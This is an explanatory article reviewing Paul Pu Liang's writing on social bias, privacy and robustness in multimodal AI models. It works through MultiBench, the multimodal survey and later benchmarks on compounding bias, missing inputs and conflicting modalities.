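# Paul Pu Liang on bias, privacy and robustness in multimodal AI models

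## What does Liang say about the risks of multimodal models, and where does he say it?

Multimodal AI models work with more than one kind of signal at once, such as a photograph and a typed question about it, or the words, voice and face of a person on video. Paul Pu Liang, who directs the Multisensory Intelligence group at MIT, studies how these models combine their inputs. Before that, at Carnegie Mellon University, he and his co-authors built MultiBench, a benchmark that runs many multimodal methods on the same fifteen datasets, and wrote a survey of the field.

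Liang's remarks on social bias, privacy, noise and misuse are spread across MultiBench (2021), the survey (2022, with a journal version in ACM Computing Surveys in 2024), his doctoral thesis (2024) and a vision paper from January 2026. He doesn't make a case about the dangers of these models in any single paper. Most of the remarks are short. They include claims, plans and a question, which is one of the most important.

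Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality as a way we perceive or express a natural phenomenon. Examples include speech from a microphone, video from a camera and force readings from a touch sensor. Fusion means combining information from two or more modalities to make one prediction, as when a speech recogniser uses video of a speaker's lips as well as the sound. A multimodal foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on several modalities and then adapt to many tasks.

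### Heterogeneous, connected, interacting

The survey rests on three principles. Modalities are heterogeneous. Text comes in discrete words and sound as a continuous signal, and each has its own typical imperfections. Modalities are also connected, as when a photo and its caption share information about the same scene. Finally, they interact, which means that new information can arise when a model combines them for a task. Liang and colleagues distinguish connections, which exist in the data whether or not anyone uses it, from interactions, which appear only when a person or a model processes the modalities together.

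Interactions between modalities come in three kinds. Redundancy is information that both modalities carry, like a smile during an obviously funny joke. Uniqueness is information that only one carries. Synergy is information that neither carries alone, and the standard example is sarcasm. When someone says "great job" in a flat voice, the words suggest praise and the voice might just be tired, so a listener needs both to recognise the sarcasm.

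In his doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Liang makes this precise. Let X₁ and X₂ be two modalities and Y the answer the model should predict. The mutual information I(X₁, X₂; Y) measures how much the two inputs together reduce uncertainty about Y, and it splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundancy, U₁ and U₂ are what each modality contributes uniquely, and S is the synergy. For example, if Y records whether two fair coins landed differently, the information they give about Y is pure synergy, because you need to see both coins to do better than chance at predicting Y.

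A model may not learn the synergy in its data. In *MULTIBENCH*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested models on a dataset of 690 video clips, mostly from television comedies, with labels for sarcasm. The best single-modality model got 68.6% right, while the best multimodal method previously proposed for this dataset got 66.3%. Only a method borrowed from another research area beat the single-modality model, at 71.8%. The test set has 138 clips, so that lead comes to four or five clips. In the thesis, Liang reports more generally that synergy is the hardest kind of interaction for existing models to learn and that redundancy is easier. A model that misses the synergy may rely on one input, which is one of the faults that the survey discusses.

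### Where risk appears in the survey

The survey divides the field into six technical challenges: representation, alignment, reasoning, generation, transference and quantification. ("Alignment" here means matching elements across modalities, such as a word and the part of an image it describes, not aligning models with human values.) Risk is not one of the six, and most of the material on it appears under quantification, the study of what multimodal datasets contain and what models learn from them.

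Liang and colleagues define modality biases there as unintended correlations between inputs and outputs, which can enter through data collection, modelling or human annotation. They name two consequences, poor performance in the real world and, more seriously, harm to underrepresented groups. Their two examples are rather different problems, and a model could have either without the other. The first is unimodal bias, where models that answer questions about images sometimes ignore the image and guess from the wording of the question. The second is social bias, where a model treats some groups of people worse than others. They write only one sentence on it, saying that recent work has found such biases compounding in multimodal systems.

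The survey's next paragraph is about noise. Photographs blur, typists hit neighbouring keys, and sensors that run in parallel can fail at the same moment. One remedy is to reconstruct a missing modality from the ones that remain, but the authors warn that errors may compound when a model does this. "Compound" here presumably means that a wrong guess about the missing input feeds into the prediction, a narrower meaning than in the sentence on social bias.

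A little later they discuss the trade-offs of adding a modality, which can be useful but takes resources to collect and process and adds noise. They ask how to formally quantify "the utility and risks of each input modality". This is a practical question because the answer may be that a developer should leave a modality out.

The authors mention misuse briefly under generation, in a passage mainly about how hard it is to evaluate generated content. They add that evaluation is even harder because people can easily produce fake news, hate speech, deepfakes and lip-synced videos, which they call serious ethical issues. They then return to user studies and automatic metrics.

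Liang and his coauthors return to the subject in the future directions at the end of the survey. They note that large language models can produce toxic speech, text that denigrates social groups, and sensitive material from their training data. All three examples come from text models. They leave to future work whether multimodal data would make these risks larger or smaller, and whether multimodal generation has ethical problems of its own. The survey therefore makes an assertion about social bias but leaves the question about generated content open, and its authors explicitly allow that adding modalities might reduce the risk.

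These passages total roughly 500 words, or about one page in a main text of some two dozen. Such brevity is unsurprising in a technical survey, but it limits how much one can conclude from the passages, which mostly cite other people's results.

### From MultiBench to the vision paper

MultiBench, the earliest of the four works, measures a model's robustness to noisy and missing inputs, its generalisation across domains, and the computing resources needed to train and run it. Liang and colleagues discuss social harm in an appendix, in a broader impact statement that covers computing resources, privacy and social bias. They ask whether a model that learns from imbalanced data would disproportionately attribute a particular emotion to people of one gender. They also point to existing methods for reducing bias in words, sentences and images, each of which deals with only one modality. They planned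 to add fairness tests, but the first version of the benchmark measured how much accuracy dropped under noise without testing whether a model's mistakes affected one group of people more than others.

Three years later, the thesis gave the subject its own section, "Real-world robustness, fairness, and privacy". The section is less than two pages long and is part of a summary of research that Liang left out of the main thesis. It describes a method for handling noisy modalities, two projects on fairness, and one on training models without collecting users' data centrally.

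Liang's own experimental work on social bias includes two fairness projects. The first, SENT-DEBIAS, reduces bias in the numerical representations that language models such as BERT compute for whole sentences. The second, A-INLP, reduces bias in text generation. It finds bias-sensitive words as it runs, whereas earlier methods used a fixed list, and Liang and his co-authors tried it on models such as GPT-2. Both projects deal only with text, but many multimodal models contain a sentence encoder, and Liang concludes that this work is critical for the safety of "language and multimodal models". That seems a fair motivation, but a developer who removes a bias from the text component does not yet know what will happen when an image carries the same bias.

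Elsewhere in the thesis, Liang says little about safety. In the abstract, he looks forward to "more general, interactive, and safe" systems. In the final chapter, he repeats the survey's question about generated content almost word for word, so he evidently still considered it open in May 2024. He also proposes that researchers develop formal guidelines for choosing modalities, which would weigh performance against concerns such as social bias and robustness.

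In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026), Liang sets out an agenda for the next decade with a new list of six challenges: integration, alignment, reasoning, generation, generalization and experience. The list no longer includes quantification, which covered bias in the survey, although measuring how modalities differ and interact remains a theme of the paper.

Liang now connects risk with scale, asking how one could predict the way "multimodal capabilities and risks change" as data, models and training grow. The discussion that follows is mainly about how to allocate a computing budget, and its examples of what gets worse with scale are technical: training becomes harder to optimise, and modalities compete inside the model. On its own, the question could be read as a call to study whether larger models do more harm, but it would be a stretch to cite the passage as a claim that social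 harms grow with scale.

In a single sentence, Liang calls fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics central to designing interactions between people and AI. He lists safety, noise and limited computing power as real-world constraints on combining modalities. In that discussion he also goes further than the earlier works by connecting the theory of interactions to robustness. Losing a modality matters more when the task depended on synergy than when the lost information was redundant. For example, losing audio would harm a sarcasm detector more than a detector of obvious jokes.

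Liang says this research aims to improve productivity, creativity and wellbeing. For responsible deployment, he wants AI agents to communicate their uncertainty and defer to human experts, image and video generators to point to the closest examples in their training data so that artists get proper credit, and benchmarks to move from single test cases towards guarantees over whole families of inputs. These are sensible design goals, but none is a measurement of harm. The share of his writing that deals with risk does not seem to have grown much over five years in which multimodal models improved enormously.

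For comparison, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems*, organise the field around safety. Their four pillars are robustness, alignment (here meaning alignment with human values), monitoring and controllability, which includes privacy and fairness as separate topics. They discuss jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its developers meant to block, and report that a single manipulated image can be enough. They also say that safety problems are more "intricate and acute" in multimodal systems than in unimodal ones, a general claim that Liang and his co-authors do not make. Their own evidence is more mixed, because they write that models combining vision and language generally hold up better than single-modality models when test data differ from training data, and that researchers do not agree on why.

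The literature on failures that cross modalities has since grown. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) lists several kinds that researchers have documented, including cases where safe inputs lead to an unsafe output. As with sarcasm, the problem lies in the combination, so checking each input separately would find nothing wrong.

### Adding, overriding and compounding

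"Combining modalities makes things worse" can mean at least three things, and different evidence is relevant to each. Suppose a company uses a model to score confidence in video interviews from the transcript and the sound of the voice. Its engineers choose a group of women and men who are equally confident. They run the model on the transcript alone, the voice alone, and both together, and each time they record how many points lower the women score than the men.

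| | Transcript alone | Voice alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Overriding | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Compounding | 4 | 6 | 9 |

With adding, each modality contributes its own fault. Both the transcript and the voice lower the women's scores, but the result is no worse than the voice alone would have given. With overriding, a fault in one modality outweighs correct evidence in another, so the fair transcript made no difference. With compounding, the combined fault is larger than that of the worst single modality. Any gap above 6 would count, whether the model summed two faults or a new one arose from how it combines words and voice.

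The engineers cannot tell the three apart from the last column alone. A gap of 6 could be overriding, or it could be the remainder of two larger faults that partly cancelled out. They also need the single-modality runs, which are hard to get for some tasks. Liang and colleagues define fusion problems as ones where a single modality is enough to make a well-defined prediction, so the comparison is always possible for these. They contrast this with answering questions about images. A model can guess from the question alone, but if it has only the picture, it has no question to answer.

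## Do social biases compound when modalities are combined?

Liang and colleagues devote one sentence of the survey to compounding social biases. In it, they trace these biases to gender bias in both language and vision, warn that they may be dangerous in deployed systems, and cite three papers. A year earlier, in the appendix to MultiBench, Liang and colleagues wrote more cautiously that multimodal models "can potentially compound" the biases of each modality. Whether the survey's stronger wording is justified depends on what the three papers measured.

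### Answering from memory

The same paragraph of the survey covers unimodal bias, which helps explain some of the results on gender. Its example, from a 2017 paper by Yash Goyal and colleagues, is models that ignore the image when they answer a question about it. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the image and will usually be right. Researchers responded with more carefully balanced benchmarks, such as VQA 2.0.

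More recent models have a related weakness. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs or stripes. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the edited ones was 17%. About 76% of their answers about the edited pictures fit the unedited subject instead.

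The error seems to arise after the image is encoded, when the language model combines what is in the picture with what it has learned about pumas. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vision encoders' output, it got the number of legs right 95% of the time, so the output contained the necessary information. Writing the subject's name on the edited image lowered the models' accuracy by a further two to six points.

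This differs somewhat from the fault that Goyal found, because the question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal. A model has to use the picture to recognise a puma before it can answer from memory. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy to 38%. The study covers prior knowledge of animals, logos, flags and board games, and doesn't test social groups. Still, it is a clear case of overriding, where a strong expectation defeats correct visual evidence. A stereotype about who carries a purse could plausibly override visual evidence in the same way.

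### The papers cited for compounding

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) studied models that generate images from text. They asked for pictures of people in 83 professions, using prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse", and had another model classify the people as male or female. In the version published in 2023, after the survey came out, all nine engineers that Stable Diffusion generated were men and all nine library assistants were women.

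Those are strong stereotypes, but Cho and colleagues did not compare one modality with several. Their test was not designed to show whether the stereotype comes from how the text-to-image model represents the word "engineer", from the photographs of engineers in its training data, or from both.

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, ask directly whether biases in vision and language cancel out or amplify each other. They tested VisualBERT and ViLBERT, which compute embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) from words and images together. If "man" lies closer to "lawyer" than "woman" does, the model associates the job with men. They measure such differences as effect sizes in standard deviations, where zero means no bias. They collected 10,228 images for the tests, mostly from Google Images, because two standard datasets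 of captioned photographs had too little gender and racial diversity.

Ross and colleagues found biases as large as those in text-only embeddings, or larger. However, the text-only figures came from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the models being compared were not matched. Ross and colleagues also have no score for images alone, so the combined bias might be larger than the bias in text but smaller than the bias in the images.

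The second experiment paired "woman" only with pictures of women and "man" only with pictures of men, across every occupation. These images barely reduced the bias linking gender with occupation in word embeddings, even though they included women doing jobs stereotyped as male. The bias fell from 0.91 to 0.79 in VisualBERT and from 1.80 to 1.77 in ViLBERT.

The results for race were more erratic. With matching images, ViLBERT's score for the stereotype of the angry Black woman rose from 0.26 to 1.61. Across all their tests, Ross and colleagues judge that the images weakened the biases somewhat but mostly failed to overcome them. They conclude that language dominates and vision contributes relatively little, although they write in one table caption that vision plays a significant role. If their main conclusion is right, this is a case of overriding, because biased language outweighed correct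 visual evidence.

### *Worst of Both Worlds*

The third paper, Srinivasan and Bisk's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2021), has a subtitle that begins "Biases Compound". It tested VL-BERT, a relative of the language model BERT that learned from images paired with text. Given "The woman is carrying a ___", both models assign a probability to each word that could fill the blank. The paper measured how much the probability of an object such as a purse depends on the person's gender.

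For an object E and a gender g, they define an association score:

S(E, g) = ln [ P(E | g) / P(E | g_N) ]

P(E | g) is the probability of the object when the caption or photograph contains a person of gender g, and P(E | g_N) is its probability in a neutral comparison. A positive score means that the gender cue makes the object more likely. The bias score is the female score minus the male one:

B(E) = S(E, f) − S(E, m)

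A positive B means the model associates the object more with women, and a negative B more with men. Suppose VL-BERT gives "purse" a probability of 0.30 after "woman", 0.05 after "man" and 0.10 after "person" (these numbers are invented). Then S is ln 3, or about 1.10, for women and ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for men, so B is ln 6, or about 1.79. The neutral probability cancels out, so B depends only on the ratio of 0.30 to 0.05.

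Srinivasan and Bisk apply these scores to three possible sources of bias:

| Source | What they vary | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Language context | "Man" or "woman" in the caption, with a photograph | "Person" in the caption |
| Visual context | A man or a woman in the photograph, with "person" in the caption | No photograph |
| Pretraining | "Man" or "woman" in the caption, without a photograph | The same caption given to text-only BERT |

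For pretraining, the comparison is with another model, so B equals VL-BERT's bias minus BERT's bias. It measures how much the bias changed, but by itself it doesn't show whether VL-BERT is more or less stereotyped than BERT.

The first experiment used six objects in three pairs: apron and suit, purse and briefcase, wine and beer. For each object, the researchers collected twelve photographs, half showing men and half showing women. A caption about a woman made "purse" much more likely, and a caption about a man made it much less likely. Photographs of women raised the model's confidence in purses and aprons, while photographs of men raised it for briefcases and beer. For suits and wine, gender made little difference in either modality.

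In some cases, the model's probabilities also followed a stereotype rather than the object plainly visible in the picture. Srinivasan and Bisk show this with a few photographs but do not report how often it happened.

For the second experiment, they asked ten people about fifty objects and kept the forty that a majority labelled with the same gender stereotype. VL-BERT's bias matched the stereotype for most of them. This experiment was larger but used no photographs, because it tested how training on images had changed the model's language. The evidence about gender cues in pictures therefore rests on six objects and 72 photographs.

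In both experiments, pretraining shifted most objects towards men. Such a shift would strengthen the stereotype for a briefcase but weaken it for a purse. Suppose BERT had given "purse" a probability of 0.40 after "woman" and 0.02 after "man", a bias of ln 20, or about 3.00. VL-BERT's 1.79 would then be a shift of 1.2 towards men, and a smaller bias. Similarly, VL-BERT associates cats with women less strongly than BERT does. It also associates cigars with men less strongly, so not every object shifted towards men.

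These results show adding, because captions and photographs each contributed a gender bias, and they also show some overriding. They do not show that the joint bias exceeds the worst single source. That would require a score comparing a woman in both the caption and the photograph with a man in both, and the score would have to be larger than either of the separate ones, but the researchers do not report it.

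The title's claim is untested and may still be true. If the two effects added together, a bias of 1.79 from the caption and 0.50 from the photograph would make 2.29, which would count as compounding. But the gender in the photograph is redundant once the caption contains the word "woman", so a model may respond to it much less than it would if the caption didn't mention gender.

The survey's sentence is reasonable if "compounding" means only that both modalities contribute bias. But none of the three papers shows that combining modalities produces more bias than the more biased modality does alone.

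### Comparing one modality with several

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, made a more direct comparison. They recorded mock job interviews on video with 733 people, mainly undergraduates, and trained raters scored how hireable each person seemed. They then built models to predict these scores from the person's words, tone of voice and visible behaviour, separately and in combination. They tested for bias by checking whether the predictions were equally accurate for women and men, and for fairness by checking whether an employer using the predictions would hire the two groups at similar rates.

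Combining the modalities made predictions only slightly more accurate than using words alone, and it made them more biased and less fair. But words were the least biased of the three modalities, so this headline result doesn't show that biases compound. Showing that would require comparing the combined model with the most biased modality. Even without compounding, one would expect adding more biased modalities to words to produce a level of bias between those of the least and most biased modalities. The finding still matters to employers, because a system that used only the transcript would have been about as accurate and less biased.

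Booth and colleagues offer a general reason to expect biases to compound. Each new feature can give a model more information about the quality it is supposed to measure, but also about things that should be irrelevant. The pitch of a voice, for instance, may reveal a little about confidence and a lot about gender. However, their study treats the raters' scores as the truth, so if the raters undervalued women, a model that accurately reproduced their scores would pass the test for bias.

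*Edu-MMBias* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in educational settings, includes a test of GPT-4o in which bias was negligible with text descriptions but rose sharply with images, especially for race, socioeconomic status and health. The proposed explanation is that training has taught the model to avoid stereotypes in response to text, but this caution doesn't carry over to images. If so, an audit that used only text would have missed the problem. However, the test compares text with images, so it doesn't show whether the two together produce more bias than images alone.

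Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested twenty models for societal bias. Older benchmarks ask a model to guess things like whether the person in a photo is a CEO or a secretary, and many models now refuse. GPT-5 declined 97% of the prompts sampled from one such benchmark. The researchers instead attached a photo as if it showed the user and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. They then scored how much the characters' jobs and other traits differed between male and female users, from 0 (no difference) to 100.

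Every model wrote different stories depending on the user's gender. Men got more stories about mechanics and women more about nurses. The scores ranged from about 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 48 for InternVL3.5-14B, an open model. The differences were mostly much smaller when the models explained technical terms or answered exam questions, so a bias in fiction doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks.

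All of these scores come from tests with a photograph, so they measure how biased the models are when given an image, but not whether the image made them more biased than text would have. Scores can also differ considerably between versions of one model. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 37.8 for gender bias in stories, while its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 27.3. To find out what images add, researchers would need to keep the model fixed and change only the input.

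### Reducing and testing for bias

Methods for reducing bias in a single modality already exist, including Liang's own for text. Booth and colleagues tried two methods on the combined interview models. One rescaled each feature separately for women and men. This made gender harder to detect from voice and visible behaviour, but not from words, and US law has banned adjusting test scores by group in hiring since 1991.

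The other method gradually removed the features that revealed the most about gender. This reduced accuracy somewhat but nearly eliminated the measured bias, except in the model that used only visible behaviour. After this pruning, the model that used all three modalities had the best overall balance of accuracy, bias and fairness, and the model that used only words was almost as good. So adding modalities does not necessarily make a model less fair, at least when its developers can inspect the features and discard some. That is much harder in a large neural network, where no single input or number represents gender.

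Hirota and colleagues suggest monitoring large models continuously. They found less bias in proprietary models than in open ones, and think companies' ongoing testing and updates may be part of the reason. This is plausible, but proprietary and open models differ in many other ways.

In MultiBench, Liang and colleagues proposed much of the missing research for future versions of the benchmark. They planned to have people annotate the datasets for bias, add algorithms that reduce it, and compare the biases of multimodal models with those of models trained on one modality. That comparison is needed to tell whether biases compound or only add up when modalities are combined. The fairness projects in Liang's 2024 thesis dealt only with text.

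Part of the plan would not need new annotations. One of the benchmark's datasets, MIMIC, contains hospital records that pair hourly measurements with a table of facts about each patient, including gender and ethnicity. Researchers could train one model on the measurements, one on the table and one on both, and then check which model's errors are most unequal across groups of patients.

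## Does another modality make a model more robust or more fragile?

Liang and his co-authors think another modality can make a model either more robust or more fragile. A second modality can compensate when the first fails, but it has faults of its own and requires more computing resources. In MultiBench, the best single modality often did fairly well, and Liang and his colleagues estimate that improving on it may take two to three times as many parameters.

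Suppose a robot has three sensors, and each fails independently 10% of the time. A model that needs all three signals will lack at least one of them 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³), nearly three times as often as a model with a single sensor lacks its only signal. A model that can work with any one of the three lacks the input it needs only when every sensor fails, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

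This fits Liang's remark in the vision paper that missing modalities are easier to handle under redundancy than under synergy. Many tasks lie between the two. If the robot needs any two of its three sensors, for example, it fails 2.8% of the time. It also matters whether the sensors fail independently. If all three share a power supply that fails 10% of the time, the spare sensors don't protect against that failure.

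Some tasks are close to the synergy end. *OmniReasoning* (2026) includes questions that require reasoning over both a video and its sound. Three models answered between 42.3% and 50.1% of them correctly with both inputs, but each lost more than half its accuracy when given only one, scoring 10.9% to 14.9% with the video alone and 16.3% to 20.4% with the sound alone.

### Noise and missing inputs

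The survey calls a modality's typical pattern of imperfections its "noise topology". These patterns differ between modalities, so a realistic test has to give each modality the kinds of imperfections typical of it.

A sarcasm detector illustrates the survey's warning that reconstructing a missing modality may compound errors. Suppose it loses the sound of someone saying "great job". A method that guesses the voice from the words would probably produce a cheerful one, and the detector would then have two apparent signs that the speaker was sincere. But the second sign is just the first one again. If the method replaces the missing X₂ with a guess g(X₁), then

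I(X₁, g(X₁); Y) = I(X₁; Y)

The guess adds no information about the answer Y, so it can't restore what only the missing voice could contribute. It can still help by giving the model redundant information in the form it expects. Liang and colleagues also note that these methods require knowing beforehand which modalities are imperfect, which is easy when a microphone is unplugged but harder when it is picking up the wrong conversation.

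MultiBench includes a related method, MCTN, which learns to translate between modalities during training and then needs only one of them at test time. MCTN did not generalise to the benchmark's humour and sarcasm datasets, as one would expect if those tasks depend on synergy.

### How MultiBench measures robustness

MultiBench has 15 datasets covering 10 modalities and 20 prediction tasks, from locating an object that a robot arm is pushing to forecasting stock prices. It also includes standard implementations of 20 multimodal methods. To test robustness, Liang and colleagues train each model on clean data and then add increasing amounts of noise to the test data.

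Some of the noise affects one modality at a time. For text, the benchmark replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard or repeats them as if a key had stuck. For images, it adds dead pixels or rotates the picture by 20 to 40 degrees, and for tables, it deletes or swaps entries. Other tests affect several modalities at once, for example by cutting the same stretch of time from the video, sound and text.

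Liang and colleagues adapt two measures that Taori and colleagues had developed for image classifiers. Both use late fusion as the baseline, a simple method that processes each modality separately and joins the results before making a prediction. Let acc_σ(f) be the accuracy of model f at noise level σ, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (complete noise). Relative robustness is the area between the model's accuracy curve and that of late fusion (LF):

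τ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − acc_σ(LF)] dσ

Effective robustness asks how quickly accuracy falls, after allowing for the model's starting point:

ρ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − β_LF(acc₀(f))] dσ

β_LF(acc₀(f)) is the late-fusion curve, shifted up or down to start at f's clean accuracy. A positive ρ means f loses less accuracy than late fusion does.

The accuracies of models A and B below come from an example that MultiBench takes from Taori and colleagues. The late-fusion figures are invented, and accuracy falls linearly as noise increases.

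| | Clean | Complete noise | Average | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

Model B has higher relative robustness because it is more accurate at every noise level. But its accuracy falls 14 points, compared with 10 for late fusion. The shifted baseline falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and averages 0.85, so B's effective robustness is 0.83 − 0.85, or −0.02. A developer who expects a certain amount of noise should still choose B. Effective robustness matters more when only clean test scores are available, because B's score of 0.90 is a misleading guide to how it will perform in use.

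### What MultiBench found

More accurate methods generally had better relative robustness, partly because the measure includes a model's initial lead in accuracy for as long as that lead lasts. For effective robustness, the trend was slightly negative. Several accurate methods lost accuracy faster after Liang and colleagues adjusted for their higher initial accuracy. They included the Multimodal Transformer, which uses attention to pick out the parts of one modality that are relevant to another. Very few methods did well on both measures. Some of the negative trend may be arithmetic, because when noise reduces a model to guessing, it loses more accuracy if it started out more accurate.

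The benchmark also compares how multimodal and single-modality models perform as noise increases. The multimodal models were much more robust in robotics and slightly more robust on hospital records. In predicting a film's genre from its poster and text, they had a large advantage when the poster was noisy but a much smaller one when the text was noisy. Liang and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on text, the more informative modality. On stock prices and app screens, some multimodal models were less robust than the best single-modality model.

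Results could also vary between very similar tasks. One method was the most robust at predicting one group of diagnoses from hospital records and the least robust at predicting another.

Developers trained these 2021 models separately for each dataset. Many were tiny by current standards. The late-fusion model for hospital records, for example, had 34,000 parameters.

### Missing and damaged inputs in newer models

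Training a model on an extra modality can make it perform worse when that modality is missing than if it had never been trained on it. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on text and images with models trained only on text, across 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. In 26 of them, the model trained on both did best when given both, but did worse than the text-only model when given only text.

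Removing the images lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, by an average of 4.7 points, but the loss ranged from 0.1 to 20.3. It tended to be larger in architectures that connect the modalities closely through cross-attention, as the Multimodal Transformer does. The researchers mostly tested modest-sized models that they had trained as classifiers, so the result may not apply to the largest general-purpose systems.

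A larger language model doesn't necessarily make a multimodal model more robust. In *MissMAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotion and sentiment, replacing the language model BERT with the stronger DeBERTaV3 raised one method's F1 score on complete data from 83.6 to 88.5. But performance also tended to fluctuate more with larger language models when modalities were missing. MultiBench found something similar.

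In the vision paper, Liang suggests preparing models for missing inputs by training them on many modalities and dropping some during training. This may reduce performance, since training with missing modalities mostly lowered the scores of existing methods in *MissMAC-Bench*.

The results differ when inputs are damaged. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 273 questions that combined text, sound, and pictures or video. They damaged each modality while leaving it understandable to people, for example by shuffling words or muting part of the sound. Of the six Gemini models tested, the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 84% on undamaged inputs and lost an average of 3.3 points under severe damage to one modality. The least accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 75% and lost 5.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also outscored the other five under all 14 kinds of damage.

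Among these models, higher accuracy went with better relative robustness, as in MultiBench, but also with smaller losses. Other evidence suggests that accuracy and robustness are only loosely linked. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 14 kinds of image damage, MMRobust-Bench, in which the two were only weakly correlated. In *BRUCE* (2026), a test on damaged science images, InternVL2.5-8B was among the most robust models, although it is far smaller than its closest rival, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. MultiBench's warning that accurate models' performance falls faster therefore seems to apply to some architectures and some kinds of failure, with little sign that it holds generally.

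Kang and colleagues also measured compounding directly, by comparing accuracy under joint damage with accuracy under the worst single kind. The studies of social bias lack this comparison. The effect of joint damage varied by model and did not simply grow with the number of damaged modalities. Damage to text and vision together was the most consistent weakness.

Oddly, when the picture was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Perhaps the models rely too heavily on text that looks mostly intact, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

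### When modalities disagree

The sensor calculation assumes that the model can identify which sensor has failed, but a faulty modality can carry a clear signal that is wrong.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, built examples in which video, sound and text all show the same thing, such as a barking dog. People could identify it from any one of the three more than 93% of the time, so the information is highly redundant. The researchers then replaced one or more modalities with unrelated content. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 90.0% with nothing replaced to 81.2% with one modality replaced and 61.6% with two. Human annotators judged the one remaining modality nearly always enough to answer.

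Redundancy in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The models relied heavily on text. Replacing it lowered their scores by 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for video and almost nothing for sound. They also stayed confident. With two modalities replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) likewise found that models rely too much on text and do badly when modalities conflict. But models don't always favour text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 models a written passage and a picture of a different passage that supported another answer. Reversing the order of the two changed which modality eight models favoured on one dataset and six on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured the picture in either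 order. Since these pictures contained only text, the results may not apply to photographs.

In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025), every model tested, including GPT-4o, gave hallucinated answers more than 40% of the time when image and text conflicted. Prompting and further training substantially lowered these rates.

An extra modality can hurt performance even when nothing is wrong with it. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models about film clips, sometimes including a false detail in the question, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. Removing the sound made three of eight open models five to six points better at catching false visual details. Another model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, got worse when it lost either sound or video.

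The models' internal states often reflected the mismatch even when their answers did not, so the problem seems to lie partly in how models use what they perceive. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94% of the false visual details but answered only about half of the ordinary visual questions correctly, partly because it rejected too many true premises.

### Choosing modalities

The guidelines that Liang wants for choosing modalities could start from the comparison that Sui and colleagues made. Let a be a model's accuracy with text and images, b its accuracy when the image is missing, and c the accuracy of a text-only model, with a > c > b. If the image is missing in a share p of cases, adding images raises average accuracy when

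(1 − p)a + pb > c, or p < (a − c) / (a − b)

Suppose a is 80%, b is 75% and c is 78%. Images are then worth adding if they are missing less than 40% of the time. If b is only 60%, the limit falls to 10%. This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting and processing images and treats every error as equally serious.

A developer could avoid the trade-off by keeping both models and switching to the text-only one whenever the image is missing. Sui and colleagues propose the neater fix of editing one layer of the multimodal model to bring it closer to the text-only model. This improved performance without images and largely preserved it with them. It still requires training a text-only model for reference, and a developer would have to adapt either approach to handle images that are present but misleading.

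For a general-purpose model, the right choice of modalities also changes from task to task. *OmniGUI* (2026) tests agents that operate smartphones. Adding sound and video lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 49.9% to 40.8% on tasks where a still image of the screen was enough, but removing them lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 10.5% on tasks that depended on them. An agent that does both kinds of task would have to decide which inputs to attend to for each one.

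### From test cases to guarantees

All of these studies test only a sample of what can go wrong. The guarantees that Liang calls for in the vision paper would cover whole families of inputs. For example, one might be that a model's answer never changes when someone rotates the image by any angle up to 40 degrees. MultiBench tests only some of those rotations.

This is both attractive and hard because there are so many possible combinations of damage. Kang and colleagues use four kinds of damage for text, seven for vision and three for sound, at up to four levels of severity. Even with at most one kind per modality, a single question can have up to 6,408 damaged versions, and real inputs can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

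A guarantee also can't ensure a correct answer when the missing modality held information the task needs. At most, it could ensure that the model detects the problem and declines to answer. When Al Nazi and colleagues replaced all three modalities, human annotators judged that declining was right in about 98% of cases, but no model declined in more than 82%, and two declined in fewer than a quarter.

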